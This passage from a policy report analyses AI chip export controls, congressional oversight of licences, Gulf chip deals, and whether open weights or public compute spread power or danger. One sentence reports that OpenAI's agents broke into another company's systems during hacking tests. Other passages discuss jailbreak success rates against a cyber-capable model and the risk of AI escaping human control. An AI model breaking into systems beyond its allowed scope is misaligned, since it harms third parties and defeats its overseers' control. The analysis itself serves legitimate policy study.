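Without government control, chip companies decide for themselves who can buy their chips. Nvidia's directors answer to shareholders rather than voters. When a product is scarce and could help a foreign army, there is a strong case for giving an elected government the final say, even if it sometimes uses that power badly.

The Megaspeed case gives this view some support. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after Commerce asked for its records. Nvidia has since required location checks for some foreign customers and formed a committee to oversee export compliance. Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a "robust effort" to prevent chips from leaking to China. Nvidia would have had less reason to stop the sales or tighten its compliance without outside pressure.

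Elections can also correct the government. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. The incoming leaders have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia. A president who used export controls for private ends would at least face hostile committees that can demand documents.

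Davidson and colleagues also want more government oversight of AI companies, because company executives are among the people most able to stage a coup. But export licensing is a poor way to get it. Export licences let BIS see where a chip is going, but not whether an AI developer in California is training its models to obey the chief executive, and the chips that developer uses may never leave the country. The audits that Illinois will require are much closer to what is needed. Davidson and colleagues also want the legislature to have its own technical experts, so that oversight does not simply move power from a company to the president.

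### Could Congress review licences?

In December 2025 Mast introduced the first version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. It treated chip exports like arms sales, which the administration must report to Congress in advance. Lawmakers would have had 30 days to consider any sale to an adversary of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition, Roll Call (2026) reported.

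David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, endorsed a post arguing that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". The argument has some merit, because a president can offer to loosen a control in exchange for a concession only if he is able to loosen it. But lawmakers from both parties doubted that chips of this kind should be open to negotiation at all. At a hearing that month, they and the expert witnesses warned that selling such chips could help China's military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

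Congress would also find it hard to block a sale it had reviewed. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, which the president could veto, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They might just get those votes on chips for China, but probably not often.

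A ban written into law, such as the one Congress was close to passing in December 2026, shifts the burden to the president, who then needs votes in Congress to allow a sale. Congress can block a sale by doing nothing. But the ban can stay in force long after the chips it names are no longer advanced.

### Would publication help?

With advance notice, Congress would at least have known about the H200 approvals while it could still object, and with publication everyone else would know too. The November release immediately led to questions about individual buyers, and Commerce had to answer some of them. The Nvidia scandal was already dominating the news, so it is hard to know how much the release would have achieved in a quieter month.

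It also depended on one person. ECRA allows a committee to make licence records public if it decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest, and Mast was willing to do this to a president of his own party. A more loyal chair could have kept the records confidential. It would be better if Commerce automatically published every approval, perhaps three months later, with the number of chips and the buyer's name but not the price. Some buyers would dislike this, and China's government might learn which of its companies rely on American chips, though it presumably knows that already.

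### Would the five proposed safeguards have worked?

Sastry and colleagues, whose paper set out the case for compute governance, also proposed five safeguards against its abuse. They were writing about compute policy in general, but the record since 2025 is a useful test:

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the events of 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | Little, because the disputed sales were of large numbers of AI chips |
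| Protect users' privacy | Little for licences, where the public knew too little; more for chip tracking |
| Control compute in advance only where acting afterwards would be too late | Little, because the United States cannot recall a chip from China |
| Review regularly which technology to control | Some, if BIS had to follow a schedule and publish its reasons |
| Limit officials' powers and give people procedures to challenge them | Potentially large, but Congress would have to change ECRA |

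Most of these safeguards protect people from controls that reach too far. They would do a lot to help a start-up rent a few chips or a data centre keep its customers' work private. They were not designed to stop a government from approving too much, or a president from using his influence over a supplier without issuing an order.

Even if Congress let courts review licensing decisions under the ordinary standard, the courts would probably hear challenges only to refusals. A company such as Nvidia could sue when BIS refused it a licence and force officials to explain why. Nobody would be likely to sue over an approval, because the exporter and the buyer both want it, and an ordinary citizen who fears a stronger Chinese military would struggle to show the personal injury that American courts require. Only Congress and the press would be likely to challenge a licence that should never have been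 granted.

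## Does denying chips to autocracies keep advanced AI under democratic control?

Supporters of US export controls often defend them as a way to keep the most powerful AI under democratic control. Slowing China is only part of that aim, because a democracy that stayed ahead could still lose its own checks on power, and most of the world's people cannot vote in the country that leads in AI.

### The case for a democratic lead

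Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this case most prominently. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China got that many, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. He wanted to stop China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it AI's benefits in science and medicine.

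By June 2026, Amodei was proposing a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them eventually would.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. But according to a critical response, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

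The philosopher William MacAskill, who worries more about concentrated power, reaches a similar position on chips. His Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* suggests slowing autocracies with targeted export controls and arguing against huge American-built data centres on their territory. He also wants to stop any single country, even a democracy, from becoming dominant.

The case for denial needs three things to be true:

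- An autocracy with a lead in AI could entrench itself or dominate other countries.
- Export controls can preserve the democracies' lead.
- The leading democracy will remain accountable to its people.

Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This financial interest is a reason to check the company's factual claims carefully, though it doesn't make its argument wrong.

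### Does an autocracy need the lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI could end dictators' dependence on human enforcers. The danger is real, but an autocracy can automate much of its repression without the world's best AI or even very many chips.

Suppose a government wants a language model to read 5,000 tokens of messages a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people. A modest model with 10 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the daily total is

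1.4 × 10⁹ × 5,000 × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the whole job would take about 2,000 H100s. If the system were a tenth as efficient in practice, it would take 20,000, or about 2% of the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Export controls therefore cannot plausibly prevent mass surveillance of text. They might limit the most ambitious forms of repression, because analysing video or replacing police officers with AI agents would take far more compute.

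Dominating other countries, by contrast, depends heavily on the size of the lead. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. At the growth rates used earlier, a three-year lead would require 15³, or about 3,400, times as much effective compute as the rival has. Neither country has a lead close to that size. But if AI began to automate AI research, three years of progress at today's pace might take only a few months, and a six-month lead could be much more dangerous than it is now.

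Bauschard objects that a country with high AI benchmark scores still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to build and use drones. This is a good objection to treating AI as the whole of national power, but it does not clearly count against the controls. China is strong in manufacturing, so if its AI were equally good, it might well have the stronger military. Amodei cites China's manufacturing strength as a reason to deny it chips.

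Another critique, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, says that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with few or no links to the military. This appears to understate their military links. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and the Pentagon has put Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu on its list of military-linked companies.

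### Can the controls preserve a lead?

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The evidence on Chinese developers broadly supports him, but Amodei's predictions from early 2025 have been less accurate. Amodei doubted that anyone could smuggle a million chips, but Epoch AI's upper estimate for smuggling by the end of 2025 is well above a million H100-equivalents. China probably has about two million H100-equivalents from all sources, yet its best models still trail the American ones by some months, so neither of the two outcomes Amodei described has occurred.

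Anthropic now thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington closed the loopholes. With equally good algorithms on both sides, the lag formula gives

ln(11) / ln(15) = 0.89 years

or a little under eleven months. Twelve months would take a fifteenfold advantage, and twenty-four the 225-fold one calculated earlier.

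Stopping China from learning from American models might supply the rest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, reusing published ideas and using stolen secrets. A lead of about a year therefore seems achievable, but a two-year lead would require China's compute to keep growing more slowly than America's for some time.

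A lead also has to be renewed as the technology changes. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises Washington's belief that it can "lock in" an advantage through chips, cloud infrastructure and frontier research. Amodei himself was unsure whether a unipolar world would last.

### Would the winner remain a democracy?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would defeat its own purpose. They assume, as people who favour a race already do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. They ask what follows from these assumptions, without claiming that superintelligence is coming soon or that it would decide wars.

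If an AI system could defeat China's armed forces, the few people who controlled it could probably defeat any opposition at home. A company, a project leader or part of the security services would have more power than Congress and the courts could check, so the United States could become authoritarian even if it beat an authoritarian rival. A race would increase this risk because developers would work quickly and in secret, leaving little time to design safeguards or consult the public.

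One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how much this could change the calculation. Suppose the United States can build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, with results that Washington considers equally bad. On these numbers, Washington will go ahead. Now let *c* be the chance that an American superintelligence under human control destroys American democracy, and count that as equally bad too. The risk from going ahead becomes

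10% + 90% × *c*

which exceeds 20% once *c* is above about 11%. If the chance that China would build it were 50% instead, *c* would have to be above 44%.

Not everyone would consider these outcomes equally bad. An American might prefer an American strongman to foreign domination, while someone in Kenya might see little difference. But the calculation shows that a supporter of racing needs an estimate of *c*, which most arguments for an American lead don't include.

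The argument applies less directly to export controls than to a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage, which need not involve such a race. The United States could deny chips to China while five or more American companies check one another. Forethought considers a single leading country most promising if power is spread within it and it has strong protections against a takeover.

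Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave the United States 94 in 2010 and 84 in its 2025 edition, compared with 9 for China. The Economist Intelligence Unit has classed the United States as a "flawed democracy" since its 2016 index. The United States still rates far above China, which supports preferring American leadership, but the ratings also show that American institutions can weaken. The 2025 scores cover events only up to the end of 2024, so they don't reflect the president's later dealings with Nvidia. In November 2026, voters changed the majority in both chambers of Congress, which is good evidence that elections still constrain the government.

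The indices don't show how well those institutions would survive advanced AI. A court order works partly because officials and soldiers obey it, and nobody has measured what happens when machines replace them.

Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such AI, and he proposes several safeguards. Courts or legal review panels might have an off-switch for autonomous weapons, and the government could not use fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He would also stop officials from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. These safeguards would make the third premise more plausible, but most are still proposals, while chip controls have been in force since 2022.

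### The Gulf exception

The United States does not deny countries chips simply for being autocracies. Freedom House rates the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia "Not Free", yet both can buy advanced American chips.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. If built in full, it could power four million H100s, assuming that 20,000 of them need 25 megawatts before cooling. That would be about four times the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Cooling would reduce the number of chips, but newer chips would do more work with the same power.

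That November, the Commerce Department approved a smaller but firmer volume of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. At the B300's rating under the export rules, 35,000 chips have a TPP of about 1.9 billion, more than twice the default quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country.

A July 2026 rule is titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". According to A&O Shearman, officials now presume that they will approve licences for the UAE and for country group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. Brazil, which Freedom House rates "Free", also needs a licence but gets no such presumption. A Saudi state company may therefore have a clearer path to advanced chips than a Brazilian university.

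The US government justified its 2025 deal with the UAE on grounds of investment and security. The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those on its own territory and to prevent the diversion of chips. Supporters also argue that Gulf states would otherwise buy from China, but Huawei has few chips to spare. In January 2025 Amodei knew of no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China.

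Control of the Gulf data centres is divided between the United States and the Gulf states. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, but the Commerce Secretary said that American companies would operate its data centres. Those companies must obey US law, and Washington could refuse later shipments. However, the campus is in the UAE, whose government controls the police and the power supply. The chips approved in November 2025 were for the Gulf companies themselves, G42 and Humain. Both are very close to the state, as the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42 and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain.

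By the calculation above, reading the messages of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents would take about 16 H100s, or two servers. Conditions that bar diverting the chips to China would not prevent this. If the aim is to prevent AI-enabled repression, Forethought's objection to building such sites in autocracies therefore seems right. If the aim is only to stay ahead of China, the Gulf sales are easier to defend, though during a shortage they leave fewer chips for democracies.

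### Does denial feed a race?

Export controls may give both the US and Chinese governments a reason to speed up AI development. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration adopted its controls partly because of the idea that whoever first builds human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Officials in Beijing can read the same argument. China's leaders are also unlikely to be reassured by a 2024 essay, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, in which Amodei hoped that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

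The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan, where those companies' chips are made. Bauschard says that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Denying China TSMC's best AI chips may also give it less to lose from attacking Taiwan, since a war would otherwise cut off its supply of them.

China would still have many other reasons not to invade, including American retaliation and the loss of trade. No one has shown that the controls have changed its plans for Taiwan. The risk of invasion should be greatest if superintelligence seemed close and China expected to get nothing from it. Forethought therefore suggests that the United States find credible ways to promise to share the benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty.

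Supporters of denying chips reply that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. Anthropic expects that if Chinese developers were close behind, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. With a comfortable lead, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous moment and still be ahead, and it could bargain with China from a stronger position.

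ChinaTalk gives this reply some support. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait to learn from them. Limiting the compute American companies use would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

Both sides may be right about different risks. A larger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners but gives the rival more reason to attack before it is too late. Katzke and Futerman explain that spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal American research, the lead disappears, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

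A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing AI development in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". American developers also compete with one another, and holding back China does not reduce that competition. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. So far, the evidence that the lead has led to more caution is weak.

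Could the two countries simply agree to hold back? Katzke and Futerman think so, because they see the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 points, while the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

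10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

so a state needs to be only 11% confident in its rival. This low figure depends on winning alone being worth little. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the required confidence would rise to 50%. Above 10 points, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. Those who think an American victory would be wonderful and those who think it would be a disaster are therefore playing different games. Forethought expects a strong temptation to cheat but thinks that repeated dealings and good spying could make cooperation easier.

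The Cairo Review overstates the case when it claims that American policy rules out international safety rules altogether. Its author attended a meeting in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began, where China presented its new network of AI safety organisations. But the controls give China a reason to distrust American proposals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

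### What say do other democracies have?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and belongs to American companies, so the democracies' lead is mostly an American lead. Citizens of other democracies therefore depend on decisions by the US government, which they can't vote out.

Amodei's coalition would let each member keep full authority over its own affairs. But the MATCH Act, which he calls a good first step, would impose US controls on allied companies if negotiations failed. Dutch voters would then bear some of the cost of a policy their parliament had not accepted. Taiwan's position is worse, because its people would suffer first if the controls helped provoke a war.

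Democracies outside the American alliance have even less influence. India was not among the 18 countries that the Diffusion Rule would have let buy chips without limit. Brazilians may send BIS comments on the November 2026 rule, but BIS does not have to follow them.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that this exclusion would make the coalition less effective as well as less fair. An AI-designed disease would cross borders whether or not a country belonged to the coalition. Preventing one would require inspections in places where political trust is low, and governments are more likely to cooperate with rules they helped write. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. He proposes starting a United Nations process on verification and giving the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central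 role in setting standards.

Ryan takes as a model the nuclear non-proliferation system, which includes rivals as well as allies. The system is a mixed precedent for equality among states, because its treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids the other members to acquire nuclear weapons. But those other members signed the treaty and can take part in reviewing it, whereas Brazil and Malaysia have no comparable role in US chip rules.

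Allied democracies also have influence through the supply chain. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could bargain over chips and machines that the United States cannot quickly replace, and suggests that Germany and Japan build factories for the most advanced chips. This would give their citizens a say through their governments. It would work best if those governments acted together, since the Netherlands alone would find it hard to resist American pressure on ASML. India and Brazil have no equivalent leverage, so spreading chip factories more widely among rich allies would do little for most people who live in democracies.

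## Would wider access to compute and models spread power or spread danger?

Countries without chip factories have little influence over American chip policy, and most individuals have none. Governments and companies could instead give them more access to the technology by selling chips freely, publishing model weights or funding public data centres. That would make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, but it would also give many more people access to dangerous capabilities.

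### The case for wide access

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues against proposals to license frontier models. He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can only keep the model itself from the public and let people use it through a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff would still have full access, so they could retrain the model, study its internals and use it to build the next one. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, those insiders would have enormous power over everyone else, including the regulators.

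Howard also doubts that restrictions would stop the worst people, who could steal the weights, bribe someone or get themselves hired. He would rather regulate risky uses of AI and make companies disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

Some of Howard's argument has aged badly. He wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Howard also thought volunteers could train frontier models on their gaming computers, but the leading developers still need huge data centres. His point about insiders has held up much better.

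Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton make a more practical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They prefer strengthening society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm (resilience) to trying to keep a capability from spreading (nonproliferation). Nuclear nonproliferation works tolerably well because bombs need enriched uranium, but they argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so governments would have to restrict open models, then hosted ones, and perhaps even where researchers may work. A discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls.

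Critics who reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium underrate how much chips limit who can train a frontier model. But the comparison does fail for a finished model, which may need only a few dozen chips to run.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools have helped defenders a lot, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading websites. They also accept that restricting the most advanced AI might help defenders in the short run.

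The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, worries more about corporate power. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes how start-ups must get computing credits or contracts from large cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Those companies profit when AI research requires enormous data centres, so they have a reason to keep it that way. On this view, companies that the public didn't choose already restrict access to AI.

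Publishing model weights would only partly solve the problem of concentrated power. *Open for Business* (2023) points out that even "open" AI relies on costly resources that a few large companies hold.

### What could one hostile user do?

One argument for restricting access is that the more people have a powerful model, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to do harm. Suppose one person in a million would use it to attack a hospital or a power grid. If a company gives the model to 1,000 people, there is about a 0.1% chance that the group includes such a person. If ten million people download it, about ten of them would be attackers. Sharing AI widely may make a coup harder, because rivals can resist, but it doesn't make these ten people less dangerous unless defences improve too.

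OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the company's GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" in cyber security, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can already find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra created a file that took control of a computer when someone opened it in a hardened browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user administrator rights.

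OpenAI ran these tests itself and sells cyber defence, so it has some reason to advertise Astra's skill. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a less flattering result, 42.4% on a test called ExploitGym, but an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw.

Max Justicz, a start-up founder who looks for software flaws as a hobby, used a much less capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to examine some code. Within two hours, it found a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular operating system. He reported the flaw, and the software's maintainers fixed it. According to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Justicz only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join OpenAI's programme for defenders. Wide access let an amateur make many servers safer, but a malicious amateur might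 have found the same flaw.

Biological misuse is more frightening, though the evidence is weaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that AI could let one motivated person do what once took teams of experts. Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that OpenAI, describing its Deep Research system, said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises the concern that if someone runs an open model on a private computer, no company can notice the misuse or cut off access.

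Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can already restrict access to some of these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They are right that a model alone isn't enough to make a weapon, but a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. The case for restricting models is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even though there is less evidence of what models can do in biology.

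### Who gets Astra's cyber functions?

OpenAI has responded to the risk by releasing Astra in stages. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that ordinary customers can use Astra to review and patch code, but that it refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme are due to get them next. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

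In November 2026 OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it says is better than Astra at most cyber tasks. It is available only to some customers of Daybreak Red, a higher tier for people who test security by attacking systems.

These limits are imperfect. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber work, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twelve times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors high-risk users across conversations, which should make repeated attempts harder.

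Staged access has already helped people who will never use these models, because they benefit when they install patches for flaws the models found. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search for flaws in Linux, which runs much of the internet, and found 948 potential issues for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

But OpenAI decides who gets the models. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, Ukraine and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. All are American allies or partners. Other governments may have access too, but they have no right to it.

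Anthropic's similar programme, Project Glasswing, gave its Claude Mythos model to 13 large American companies. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social media summary of a paper on the results. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, but about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been improving anyway. Still, a programme like this is likely to protect rich and well-connected companies before small hospitals and water utilities.

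### How much time does restriction buy?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes a middle position. She distinguishes keeping up with the frontier, which gets more expensive every year, from reaching a fixed capability, which gets cheaper. A government that wants to limit who can build the world's best model can focus on a few huge data centres. If it wants to keep terrorists from ever getting a model that can attack a power grid, it must eventually police small computers too. She therefore treats the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare.

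Suppose a model that can attack power grids first costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 3.6 a year. That rate comes from the image-recognition data in Section 2, so it is only an illustration. A criminal group with $1 million could train its own after

ln(100,000,000 / 1,000,000) / ln(3.6) = 4.61 / 1.28 = 3.6 years

If the cost fell tenfold a year instead, the group would need to wait only two years.

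A group can get an advanced model much sooner if someone else publishes one, because it doesn't have to train its own. The best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills by only four to five months on short tasks, though by more on long simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

More recent tests show a similar pattern. The company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol, a restricted OpenAI model, completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open model from DeepSeek completed 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. But each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

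In another test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the Israeli security firm A Security had planted in web applications, more than any closed model tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that this result doesn't mean the Chinese models are better in general. Finding planted flaws is also much easier than breaking into a hardened browser, which Astra did.

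If the buffer before a capability spreads lasts five months and power companies need 18 months to repair their most important systems, they will be exposed for 13 months. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread, and researchers can forecast the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner.

Voluntary delays have been short so far. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Export controls might do more, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. By the lag formula, halving those companies' effective compute would add about three months to the lag. To cover the remaining ten months, power companies would have to start work that long before any frontier model could attack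 them.

This is one of the better arguments for export controls, because it doesn't depend on defeating China. But the controls would also concentrate power, since only a few American companies and the customers they chose would have the capability during those extra three months.

Delaying access is justified only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Toner suggests that governments train the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that societies should reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is currently good at such work, which needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies. If they are right, restriction may mostly postpone the damage while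 companies keep their privileged access.

Toner acknowledges that this strategy could fail if several new threats arrive at once or if society needs longer to adapt than the buffer allows. She is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Chips, weights or a hosted service?

"Access to AI" can mean very different amounts of independence:

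| Access | What the user can do | Who can take it away | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Get answers and have agents do work | The provider, at any time | The provider's continued permission |
| Published weights | Run, study and retrain the model | Nobody, once the user has a copy | Chips to run it, and someone to publish better models |
| Owned chips | Run or train any suitable model | The holder of a licensing key, if the chips need one | Weights, or the staff and data to train a model |

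The provider can also change a hosted service without ending it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes how Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers complained. Justicz believes OpenAI recently made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws. OpenAI may have had good security reasons, but users could not keep the old version.

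An organization with enough chips could run a model with published weights itself. NATO, for example, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through OpenAI. An open model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, and an H100 performs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at 40% of peak speed. If serving users were only a tenth as efficient as that, one chip could process nearly 90 million tokens a day, and NATO would need about 115 chips. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost around $165,000 a month.

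An institution like NATO could therefore leave OpenAI if an open model were good enough for its work. Independence is much harder for a whole country. If ten million people each had an AI agent that used a million tokens a day, running the same model for them would take about 115,000 H100s. A government with the weights but not the chips would have to rent chips, probably from an American cloud company, and could still lose access.

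### How large are the public alternatives?

Public computing programmes could reduce this dependence, but the known ones are small compared with private data centres. In 2023 the UK planned to spend £100 million (about $125 million) on public compute, enough to rent about 7,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. The largest private data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, an estimate based on its size relative to Huawei's Inner Mongolian site.

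| Programme | Approximate size in H100s | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UK plan of 2023, if spent on a year's rental | 7,000 | 0.6% |
| China's national computing network, target for 2025 | 75,000 | 6% |
| Purchases approved for Humain of Saudi Arabia, or for G42 of the UAE | 120,000 each | 10% each |

The figures for China and the Gulf are targets and permissions, so they don't show how many chips are running. Governments have announced larger programmes since 2023, but a programme that rented $1 billion of compute a year would still have less than 5% as much as Colossus 2. Renting as much as Colossus 2 has would cost about $21 billion a year.

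A small programme can still be useful. With 7,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, university researchers could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. At the 16-bit precision usual in training, each chip would perform about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, half its 8-bit rate. The researchers could also use the chips to test open models for dangerous capabilities or to run them for courts and legislatures. This access matters because, according to Vipra and Myers West, the largest academic model had used only 1% as much compute as the largest industrial one.

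Whether wider access spreads power also depends on who owns the chips. Vipra and Myers West warn that the original plan for America's National AI Research Resource would have amounted to contracts with one or a few big cloud companies. That would have given researchers more compute while giving the companies another customer. In the Gulf, Humain and G42 own their chips, but both are so close to their countries' rulers that a national AI project may give citizens no more say than a private one would.

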